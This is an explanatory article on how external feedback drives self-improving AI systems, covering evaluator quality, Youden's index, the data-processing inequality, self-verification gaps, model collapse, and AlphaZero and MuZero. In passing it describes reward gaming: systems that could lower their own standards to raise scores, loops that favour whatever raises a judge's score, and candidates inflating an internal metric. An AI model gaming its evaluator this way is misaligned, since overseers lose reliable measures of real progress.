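# The role of external feedback in self-improving AI systems

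## How a self-improvement loop works and where feedback enters

A self-improving AI system helps improve itself or its own work. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine might be the last invention people need to make. For decades it remained a subject for theorists. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that parts of it are now routine engineering, with language models revising their own drafts, training on data they generated and rewriting the software around them.

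A self-improving system needs a standard for what counts as better. Its *evaluator*, which may be a test suite, a human rater or another model, applies that standard by giving each attempt a score or a verdict. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that feedback gives learning its direction, and that without it a system merely modifies itself. The source of the feedback therefore matters a great deal.

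### One round of the loop

Most self-improving AI systems repeat five steps: choosing a task, making attempts at it, judging the attempts, keeping or rewarding some of them, and changing the system accordingly. This cycle is called a *self-improvement loop*.

Suppose a language model is learning to write a sorting function. Its designers supply the task (return a list of numbers in ascending order) and four tests, each a list with its correct sorted version. The model's *weights*, the billions of adjustable numbers in its neural network, determine the probability of every possible next word given the text so far. The rule this gives for choosing the next word is the model's *policy*. The model draws words at random according to these probabilities, so eight requests can produce eight different programs.

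Suppose five of the eight programs contain the same bug. They convert the list to a set before sorting, and a set holds each number only once, so [5, 5, 1] comes out as [1, 5]. The other three correctly return [1, 5, 5]. A computer runs all eight against the tests, and three pass. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is called *pass@1*, and the estimate here is 3/8, or 37.5%.

Each attempt then gets a numerical *reward*, which is 1 if the program passed every test and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of training methods that adjust a policy to make choices followed by high reward more likely. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, group relative policy optimization, which scores each attempt against the others in its group. In a simplified version of this calculation, the average reward is 0.375, so a passing program's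 reward is 0.625 above the average and a failing program's is 0.375 below it. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to these differences, making the three passing programs more likely and the five failing ones less likely. The next round uses the new weights, and if all goes well, six of its eight programs pass.

The tests supplied information the model lacked. Among the model's answers, the wrong program won by five votes to three, so a loop that rewarded the most common program would have reinforced the bug.

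Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write a round as a formula:

A(t+1) = R( A(t), F(P(A(t))) )

Here A(t) is the whole system in round t. P proposes a changed version of it, F returns that version with feedback, and R determines what carries over to the next round. The formula most directly fits a loop whose evaluator judges a changed system. In the sorting example, the evaluator instead judges pieces of work, and the training procedure uses those judgments to change the system.

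The rule inside R matters because it determines which edits the system keeps. Some of the methods that Zhou and colleagues review keep every edit without a check. Others keep an edit only if it raises a score, which can lead them to reject useful edits. For example, a strict rule would reject better error logging that doesn't raise the score immediately but would later expose a bug.

### What a round can change

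The simplest loops change a single output. A model writes a draft, receives an error message and writes a second draft. The second draft may well be better, but the improvement doesn't carry over to later tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that even saving the draft leaves the system unchanged unless something reusable also changes.

Changes to a model's weights persist, so what it learns from one task carries over to later ones. AlphaZero improves this way by training on the results of games against itself, and STaR does so by training a model on whichever of its own chains of reasoning reach a known answer.

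A loop can also change the software around the model instead of its weights. An AI *agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, run commands and keep notes. That program, often called a *harness*, is ordinary code that a coding agent can edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its harness while keeping its model frozen.

The broadest target for self-improvement is AI research itself, which includes choosing data, launching training runs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, has already produced faster code for Google's own AI infrastructure. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that took over the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. It ran four rounds over several weeks without human involvement and scored 0.86 on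 a public leaderboard where the top human entry scored 0.87.

### What counts as outside

A-Evolve-Training worked without human review but still relied on external feedback. Midway through, its candidates were setting record scores on an internal development metric while their results on the external target did not improve. The system detected this gap, which it could not have done without the external target, and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate.

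*External feedback* is a judgement whose correctness does not depend on which answers the weights of the system being improved favour. Feedback can be external without anyone supervising the loop, as when it comes from an answer key, a simulator, a test suite or human verdicts recorded earlier. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines self-improvement to exclude continuous human supervision but allow separate verifiers, teacher models and reward models (models that predict how good an answer is).

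Physical location doesn't reliably show whether feedback is external either. Schaul imagines a *closed system*, with no inputs or outputs, that contains a mathematical agent, a stock of conjectures and a proof checker. The agent earns a point for each new proof that the checker accepts. An observer outside waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when Schaul wrote, but cannot pass any information in. The checker's feedback is external by the definition above because the checker is outside the agent, though inside the system, and the agent's confidence cannot change its result.

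In other cases, only part of the feedback is external. If the model writes its own tests for the sorting function, the computer still runs the code, but the expected answers come from the model. A model that wrongly drops duplicates in its code may also write down [1, 5] as the correct answer for [5, 5, 1], and then the buggy program passes. Chen and colleagues note that when a system generates both code and tests, the errors in the tests can match the errors in the code.

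Feedback based on written principles is also hard to classify as intrinsic or external. In Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its answers using a list of principles, people write the list and the model decides whether an answer complies. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) classifies the method as intrinsic feedback, which *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) defines as feedback the model generates from its current knowledge alone. That seems right for the model's verdicts, but the principles come from outside and the model cannot rewrite them.

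It is harder to say whether a second model acting as judge counts as external feedback. Its verdict does not depend on the first model's beliefs, but both models may have learned the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which two kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, so consulting both helped less than one might hope. A separate judge can still be useful. *CARE* (2026), which describes a training loop for customer-service agents, has an outside model diagnose failures, on the grounds that a model diagnosing its own failures would reinforce its own errors. A person then approves each new version.

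People set some of this material at the design stage, and some of it arrives new each round. In the sorting loop, the task and the four tests stay the same in the second round, but the verdicts are new because nobody has run those particular programs before. A fixed test suite can therefore supply new information for many rounds, but it cannot repair itself. Schaul stresses that reinforcement learning corrects behaviour in response to feedback without changing the feedback, so a gap in the tests at the start is still there in round fifty. A human reviewer, however, can notice in round ten what nobody thought of in round one. In the *CARE* loop, the rules change too, since business owners revise the agent's instructions and tools on their own schedule, sometimes in the middle of a round.

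### Why practical systems test changes instead of proving them

An ideal evaluator would settle in advance whether a change to the system is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out what that would take. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is worth making. "Worth making" has an exact meaning. The machine has a utility function, typically

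u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ],

which is the expected sum of the rewards it will receive from the present moment until the end of its life at time T. The theorem it must prove is that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the prospect of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not seize on the first small gain.

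Even this self-sufficient design gets its standard for improvement from outside. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the utility function, and whatever is known about the environment. Rewards tied to events in the world arrive as inputs while the machine runs.

Because the machine needs a proof before it changes itself, it must pass over some real improvements however much computing power it has. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber is not much troubled by this, since people could not prove those improvements either. The more pressing obstacle is that nobody knows how to prove, as one can prove that a sorting function sorts, that a coding agent will do better work next month if it gains a new search tool. The answer depends on how a network with billions of weights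 will respond to the tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another. Its system drops the proof requirement and tries each changed agent on a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with known pass conditions. The benchmark directly covers only those tasks, whereas a proof would cover every situation the axioms describe.

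### An ordering of evaluators

If systems must rely on evidence, the quality of that evidence matters. Chen and colleagues rank the automatic evaluators in their survey on four levels.

Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first. For the sorting function, a proof checker could confirm that for every possible list, the output is in order and contains exactly the same numbers as the input. The specification needs both conditions, because a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the first. The checker guarantees that the proof is valid, but whoever writes the specification still chooses what to prove.

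Execution and tests come next. They are reliable but incomplete. If none of the four tests had contained a repeated number, all eight programs would have passed. Chen and colleagues rank learned judges below them. These are models that score attempts by their own assessment. A judge reading the code might or might not spot the duplicate bug, and a loop that trains against the judge will favour whatever raises the judge's score. Signals from the model itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers, come last. In the example, agreement favoured the bug by five to three.

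The lower levels of this list are less reliable, but people use them because they cover more tasks. A model can produce a confidence figure for anything, including a poem, which no proof checker can grade.

The survey's main observation is that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator ranks highest. Chen and colleagues call this "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". Their caution is warranted, because a single annotator classified the papers and 74% of them date from 2026, which has left little time to scrutinize most of them. Chen and colleagues also raise a possible confound when they discuss why some topics attract so many papers. Verifiers that are easy to run exist mainly for code and mathematics, where experiments are fast and easy to publish, so the strong results may be concentrated there partly because the researchers are. A high-ranking evaluator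 also doesn't guarantee steady progress. The survey cites reinforcement learning runs for code in which pass@1 climbed and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though the reward was a checkable pass or fail.

### Fixed and changing evaluators

The loops described so far improve a system against a fixed, external evaluator, which Chen and colleagues call *bounded self-refinement*. They contrast it with *open-ended recursive self-improvement*, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement and has no fixed external reference point. Nearly all the papers they survey study the bounded kind.

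The sorting loop shows the appeal of giving up a fixed evaluator. After enough rounds, all eight programs pass, so every reward equals the average of 1 and the training step has no differences in reward to learn from. Further progress requires harder tasks or a stricter standard, such as speed. But a system that is free to set its own standard can also raise its score by lowering the standard.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves coding agents together with an AI reviewer that grades their code. The reviewer stays fixed for a stretch of the search, so that it grades every coding agent by the same standard. At the end of the stretch, a challenger can replace the reviewer only by scoring higher on a test. The test uses a fixed set of code changes with known accept-or-reject outcomes, and later also rewards rejecting code that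 the previous reviewer had accepted. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

The resulting coding agent passed 82.1% of *held-out tests*, tasks that the search never saw, compared with 75.0% for a baseline with a fixed evaluator. The reviewer supplements the benchmark's own tests, so this comparison alone cannot show how much of the gain came from changing the reviewer and how much came from having one. The system does show that a loop can revise part of its evaluator while keeping outside feedback, because neither the coding agent nor the reviewer can alter the accept-or-reject labels. Liu and colleagues describe a related system, *Who Grades the Grader*, whose creators removed this kind of outside feedback. They found that gains in the agent's skills did not by themselves establish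 that the evolved metric was valid.

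## Why selection needs information the system lacks

A round of selection improves a system only if the evaluator is more likely to accept a correct attempt than a wrong one. Even a poor evaluator can meet that condition, but it is harder to see how a system could meet it without outside information.

### The arithmetic of one round

Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, t the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct attempts, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Of all the attempts, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The correct share among the attempts kept is therefore

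p′ = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 30% of the attempts are correct to begin with. Four evaluators then give these results:

| t | f | t − f | Correct share among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.26 |

The evaluator in the second row accepts correct attempts as often as the one in the first, but it helps little because it also accepts most of the wrong ones. The third chooses at random, and the fourth makes the results worse.

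Subtracting p from p′ and simplifying gives the gain:

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

As long as some attempts are correct and some are wrong, everything on the right except t − f is positive, so the sign of t − f determines whether selection helps or hurts. Statisticians call this difference *Youden's index*, or J. In the sorting example, the four tests accepted every correct program and no buggy one, so J was 1. If no test had included a repeated number, the tests would have accepted all eight programs, and J would have been 0. A majority vote would have accepted the five buggy programs and rejected the three correct ones, so J would have been −1.

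The size of the gain depends on the ratio t/f, because selection multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by that ratio. Evaluators with the same index can therefore produce different gains. An evaluator with t = 0.1 and f = 0 has the same index as the one in the second row, but everything it keeps is correct. However, it wastes more attempts, keeping only 3% of them instead of 83%.

Small advantages add up over many rounds. If the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix of attempts kept, and the evaluator's error rates never change, the evaluator in the second row raises the share of correct attempts from 30% to 58% after ten rounds and 82% after twenty. The evaluator in the fourth row lowers it to about 6% after ten.

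### A threshold for noisy evaluators

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, proved a similar result for group relative policy optimization, the training method from the sorting example. They wanted to know whether a faulty evaluator merely slows learning down or can reverse it. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share b of wrong answers to a problem changes at the rate

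db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, b falls towards zero. If J is negative, b rises towards one, and if J is zero, training has no systematic effect. The derivation assumes small training steps, fresh attempts from the current model, and enough attempts for sampling luck to average out.

The equation also implies that a model improves fastest on problems it solves about half the time. It does not improve at all when b is 1, because there is no correct attempt to reward. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training changes the probabilities of solutions the model can already produce and cannot reliably add new ones. But their equation treats each problem separately. A real model uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on an easier problem might lead to the first correct attempt at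 a harder one.

To test the threshold, they trained a language model with 3 billion weights on 10,239 Python problems and randomly corrupted the test verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps with accurate verdicts, it solved 20.8%, and with coin-toss verdicts it solved 13.4%. With t = 0.5 and f = 0.6, as in the last row of the table above, it solved 0.16%.

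The collapse is very large for an index of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suspect that part of it came from answers that grew too long. The training software cut these off and gave them no reward, which would have pushed the real index below −0.1.

They also compared two evaluators that each had an index of 0.3. One never accepted a wrong program but rejected 70% of the correct ones, and the model trained with it reached 16.0%. The other accepted every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones, and its model reached 14.6%. Accepting wrong programs therefore did more damage than rejecting correct ones, as the ratio t/f would suggest.

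The theory predicts that any positive index eventually leads to the same final accuracy as perfect verdicts, but the training runs were too short to test this. The random errors in the experiment were also less harmful than those of many real evaluators. For example, a test suite with no repeated numbers always passes code with the duplicate bug. Its index might be well above zero on average across many tasks, but it is zero on the sorting task, so more training there would not remove the bug.

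### What a closed loop cannot learn

An index above zero requires verdicts that correlate with the truth. Information theory limits how far a system can produce such verdicts from its own output.

Suppose a model has read one news report about an election between two evenly matched candidates, and such reports name the right winner 90% of the time. When someone asks who won, the model names the reported winner in 90% of its answers and the other candidate in the rest. It is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The model can write a thousand articles about the result and train on all of them, but their only information about who won comes from that one report.

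The *data-processing inequality* makes this precise. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Here X is the real winner, Y is the report, and Z is anything the model goes on to write or learn. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the winner, and certainty would take 1 bit. However much the model writes, it cannot get past 0.53. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, applies the same inequality to models that train on their own output, and concludes that they cannot recover anything about the world that they have already lost.

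The model can still improve. If it trains on its most common answer until it gives the reported winner every time, its accuracy rises from 82% to 90%. This is *sharpening*, which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 as an account of how language models improve themselves. Training concentrates probability on the answers that were already most likely, so the model uses its existing information better without learning anything new about the world. Its accuracy stops at 90% because the report is only that reliable, and improving further would require a second source.

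Sharpening also depends on the favoured answer usually being right. In the sorting example, the favoured program had the bug, so sharpening would have lowered pass@1 from 37.5% to zero.

### What computation can add

The data-processing inequality treats anyone who holds some data as already knowing everything that follows from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this looks strange in the case of AlphaZero, which started with the rules of a game and a short learning algorithm and reached superhuman strength without studying human games. Standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, because the rules already determine the best move in every position, and that mathematicians learn nothing when they derive a theorem from axioms.

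Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by limiting the learner's computing power. They define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that such a learner can extract from data. They measure it as the information in the model that describes the data most compactly within a fixed limit on computation. Whatever remains unpredictable counts as randomness. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the model's training error curve and the curve's final level.

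In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and would need nothing else. A limited observer does better by noticing that certain clusters of cells, called gliders, keep their shape and move predictably. Running the rules therefore creates something for the limited observer to learn. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, not whether that structure will help with a particular task.

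Zenil reports a similar effect in an experiment with 48 hidden programs, each of which produced a string of ones and zeros. Predictors saw only the first 16 digits and had to predict the next 64. One method averaged the predictions of all the candidate programs that fitted the 16 digits. Its accuracy improved as Zenil let it consider longer programs, eventually reaching 74.8%. A small neural network trained on the same digits reached 54.4%, not much better than guessing. The method's extra accuracy came from computation, since the observations stayed the same. But Zenil had also helped it a great deal by supplying 11,250 candidate programs that included the right ones.

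An evaluator can help a model either by bringing in new facts or by doing computation that the model has not done. A proof checker does the second. Its verdict follows from the axioms and the proof, but it is still new information to a model that cannot tell whether the proof works. The agent in Schaul's closed system could therefore keep learning from its proof checker without contact with the outside world, but it could not work out who won an election, however much computation it did.

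### How a model can judge better than it generates

A model can sometimes act as its own evaluator, because it may be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this with the *generation-verification gap*, which is the change in accuracy when a model's answers are filtered or reweighted using a verifier's scores. For an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, the gap is p′ − p. It is 0.49 for the evaluator in the first row of the table above and −0.04 for the one in the last row.

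Improvement requires varied answers as well as a positive gap, because selecting among identical answers changes nothing. The training step must also reproduce the selected answers faithfully. The gain in accuracy is at least the gap minus any accuracy lost in training.

Song and colleagues had a range of models answer each mathematics question 128 times and then grade their own answers. With almost every grading method, the smallest models had no positive gap, even though they answered some questions correctly. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned step by step before giving a score. When the score was instead the probability a model gave to the word "Correct", the gap disappeared or turned negative for some medium-sized models. A model's ability to improve itself can therefore depend on the grading method.

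*The Future of Facts*, by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), gives three reasons why judging work can be easier than producing it. The clearest is computational. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 works. Another is aesthetic. People can recognise great writing that they could never produce, and language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own, though this kind of quality is hard to measure objectively.

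The third reason concerns facts. A person who can't recall a name may still pick it out of a list. To test whether this is also true of language models, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight models on sentences stating them. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. A model can therefore still recognize some facts that it no longer produces in its own answers.

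Yet Song and colleagues found that most models could not improve themselves on tasks that depend on retrieving information. The two findings are compatible. If a model never produces the right name, p is zero and no evaluator can select that name. Davidson and colleagues also tested judgement mostly on wrong answers that the researchers supplied. A model's own wrong answers are plausible to it, so they are probably harder for it to reject.

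Facts that change cause another problem. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models began giving the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A judge that accepts both answers has an index near zero on the updated fact.

Self-judgement also stops producing gains. Song and colleagues found that the gap between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them fell to about zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size, and that the answers became less varied. A plausible explanation is that each round teaches the model to produce some of the good answers it could already recognise, until there is little left to learn this way.

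### When the share of outside data shrinks

Zenil makes the stronger claim that closed loops get worse over time. The argument concerns loops with no selection, where each round trains a new model on a mixture of fresh data from the world (share α) and the previous model's output (share 1 − α). In the first version of the paper, Zenil argues that the model inevitably degrades if α shrinks towards zero.

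When each model is trained on the previous model's output, variety is lost and errors accumulate. A phrase that appears once in a thousand texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. If it is absent and the next model copies the sample exactly, the phrase is permanently lost. Over many rounds, such losses contribute to *model collapse*. Each round of copying also adds a small random error, which fresh data would help correct. As the share of fresh data approaches zero, these errors build up and the models drift further from the truth.

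Whether degradation is inevitable depends on how fast α shrinks and how large the copying errors are. If each new model copies its mixture perfectly, every round removes a fraction α of the remaining distance from the truth. When α runs through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the distance after the round with α = 1/n is 1/n of the original, so it approaches zero even though α does too. When α runs through 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the distance never falls below half of the original. The outcomes differ because the values of α add up to infinity in the first case but not in the second. In the revised paper, Zenil accepts this correction to the first version.

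The original conclusion holds again if each round adds random copying errors of a fixed size. With a small constant α, the variance of the accumulated error stays at roughly σ²/(2α), where σ² is the variance added per round. This variance grows without limit as α approaches zero. Larger samples could prevent this growth by making each round's error smaller.

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that there is no selection. Once an evaluator with a positive index filters the output, the new model no longer trains on a plain copy of the old one. Zenil accepts that games and compilers can drive improvement without fresh data, but rightly argues that open-ended fields have no perfect verifier. However, the threshold found by Rad and colleagues suggests that a loop needs verdicts that are better than chance, not perfect, on the tasks where it is meant to improve.

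Zenil's revised paper also tests closed loops directly, again with 48 hidden programs. Three loops started from the same eight digits of each string and added one digit to their evidence in each of 14 rounds. The closed loop added a digit predicted by its current best guess at the program. The second loop received the true digit at a randomly chosen position. The third received the true digit at the position where its leading candidate programs disagreed most.

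| Loop | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Hidden programs identified |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| Random outside checks | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| Chosen outside checks | 1.000 | 100% |

The closed loop stayed close to where it began, so this experiment supports the claim that closed loops cannot learn new facts more than the claim that they decay. All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so checking for consistency could not have revealed which one was failing.

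The result is not very surprising, because eight binary digits can distinguish at most 256 possibilities, far fewer than the 11,250 candidate programs, and the closed loop never received more. Still, 14 true digits were enough to raise accuracy from near chance to 99%, even when nobody chose them carefully. However, the loops searched through short programs, and Zenil did not run the same comparison on a large language model.

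### Noise and bias in the evaluator

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) describes every self-improving system as a generator that makes attempts, a verifier that scores them and an updater that changes the system. If the verifier gives every attempt the same score, the expected change is zero. This result extends the case where t equals f to any training method that adjusts weights in proportion to scores.

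Chojecki's main result, the *Variance Inequality*, is a condition under which a small update should improve the system on average:

ρ > (ηL/2) (ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V)).

On the left, ρ measures how well the verifier's scores direct the update toward real improvement. On the right, η is the size of the update, and L is an upper limit on how sharply the true score can curve as the weights change. SNR(G) and SNR(V) are the *signal-to-noise ratios* of generation and verification, which are low when random errors are large relative to the useful signal.

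Suppose ρ is 1, ηL is 0.1 and SNR(G) is 0.1. With a noiseless verifier, the right-hand side is 0.55 and the condition holds. If the model judges its own work and its judgements are as noisy as its attempts, the right-hand side becomes 1.05 and the condition fails. Chojecki calls this the "Hallucination Barrier" and uses it to explain why models that simply check their own answers often fail to improve.

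Smaller updates can overcome the barrier. Halving the size of the update lowers the right-hand side to about 0.53, and the condition holds again. Chojecki proves that whenever ρ is positive, some small enough update works. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still improve. Random noise slows learning, much as Rad and colleagues found, but doesn't rule it out.

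The more serious obstacle is *bias*, meaning errors in the same direction every time. Chojecki's theorem assumes negligible bias, small updates, a smoothly varying score, and random errors in generation that are unrelated to those in verification. Engineers can choose small updates, and a model's average success rate usually varies smoothly with its weights, but the assumptions about errors are harder to satisfy.

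AlphaZero's feedback comes close to having no noise or bias. The rules of Go determine the winner without error, and winning is exactly what AlphaZero's designers wanted it to do. Chojecki puts code with unit tests in the same nearly noiseless category. Unit tests do have little noise, but they can be biased, since a test suite with a gap misses the same bug on every run.

Panels of AI judges meet the assumptions less well. Chojecki shows that averaging the scores of M judges divides the variance of their noise by M, provided their errors are independent. Liu and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that the errors are often correlated. If the correlation between every pair of judges' errors is 0.5, averaging ten judges' scores leaves 55% of a single judge's noise variance, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

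A model that judges itself fits the assumptions worst. Chojecki calculates the barrier by setting ρ to about 1 and ignoring bias, which leaves out the mistakes the model makes both as author and as judge. The model will approve such a mistake no matter how many times it checks, and smaller updates will only make it learn the mistake more slowly.

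## Games: rules and results as feedback

AlphaZero, developed by the AI laboratory DeepMind, learns by *self-play*, in which a system supplies its own opponents or tasks. The rules of the game determine who won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random weights and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within a day of training.

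Go had been especially hard for earlier methods. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, nobody had found successful hand-written rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn from records of games or from self-play.

### One position through AlphaZero

AlphaZero has a single neural network. Given a position s, the network outputs p, a list of probabilities for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result for the player about to move. The estimate ranges from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). At first both outputs are meaningless because the weights are random.

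Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which during training consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the way there. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

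Q + kP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the factor k starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term favours moves with a high P and a low n. It shrinks as n grows, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

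Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its value estimate v is 0.1. The search finds a strong reply to A. On a scale from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the simulations average 0.5 after A, 0.6 after B and 0.4 after C. If those averages hold steady, the formula assigns about 184 simulations to A, 600 to B and 16 to C. These shares form the search's move distribution, π, which is (0.23, 0.75, 0.02), so the most probable move changes from A to B.

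The program picks a move at random according to π and plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose the player who faced our position goes on to win, so that z is +1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's error:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one, which here gives (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second compares the network's move probabilities with the search's. It multiplies each entry of π by the logarithm of the matching entry of p, sums the products and reverses the sign. Here it is 1.07, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.63 if p equalled π. In the third term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant. This term keeps the weights small,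 which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

The update therefore raises v and shifts probability from A to B. The next search starts from better guesses, uses more of its simulations on good moves and produces a better π for the network to learn from.

A single win is weak evidence about one position, since the loser may have blundered thirty moves later. But over many games, the v that minimises the squared error is the average result. If similar positions lead to 60 wins, 10 draws and 30 losses, v settles at 0.3.

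After 44 million training games of chess, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

### What the rules supply

AlphaZero produces most of its own training material, including both opponents, the positions they reach, the search distribution π and the estimate v. Its designers supply the legal moves, the position each move leads to, when the game ends and how the winner is determined. Silver and colleagues list only a few other inputs, such as the board's grid layout and a maximum length after which a chess or shogi game counts as a draw.

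The results themselves contain very little data. A chess game has three possible outcomes, so its result carries at most 1.6 bits. The results of all 44 million games would fit into nine megabytes. Like a proof checker's verdict, these bits come from computation and not from new facts about the world.

Every value estimate depends on game results. The search improves on the network's first guess only if its average values favour better moves. Those averages come mostly from the network's value estimate, v, which is informative only because training moves it towards the game's result, z. (A few simulations reach the end of a game, where the rules supply the value directly.) Nothing else in the loop favours winning, so the same program would learn to get checkmated if the designers reversed the scoring.

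### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules both during its search and at the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues showed with its successor, MuZero, how much less a system can rely on the rules.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal replies and recognise a finished game. MuZero replaces all of this with a learned model. One part of the network turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts the policy and the value. The hidden states don't have to match real positions, because the network is trained only to predict reward, policy and value accurately.

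MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. In Go, its learned model remained effective when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. On 57 Atari games, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

MuZero still needs the real rules during training. It plans with its own learned model but plays each chosen move in the real game, which limits it to legal moves and returns the rewards and results used to train the model. MuZero therefore shows that a system can learn a simulator good enough for planning, but not that the simulator could also decide who won.

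### Estimates trained on other estimates

Many game-playing systems don't wait for the final result. They train the value of one position partly on the estimated value of the next, a method called *bootstrapping*. The Diplomacy program in Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, uses an update of this kind:

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α(r + γV′).

V(s) is the current estimate for position s, α sets the size of the update, and r is the real reward. V′ is the average estimate for the positions that could come next, weighted by how likely the players are to reach them. The discount γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

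If winning gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 1, the estimated value of a position one move from a certain win moves towards 1. The estimate for the position before it then does the same, and the result spreads backwards through the game. Without the reward r, if every position has the same value, whether 0.4 or −0.9, each estimate equals the next and no update changes anything. The estimates are consistent but contain no information about who is winning. If γ is 0.99 and there is still no reward, each round of updates pulls the estimates closer to zero, until won and lost positions look the same.

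Bootstrapping, or training value estimates on later estimates, is safe only as long as real rewards keep entering the targets. For Atari, MuZero's value targets add several real rewards to an estimate of all the rewards after them. For board games, its targets use only the final result.

### When a loop never sees a win

An exact evaluator is also of little use if every attempt gets the same score. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem in an online strategy game where two players build armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. Their agent received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward. An untrained agent hardly ever found the enemy general, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

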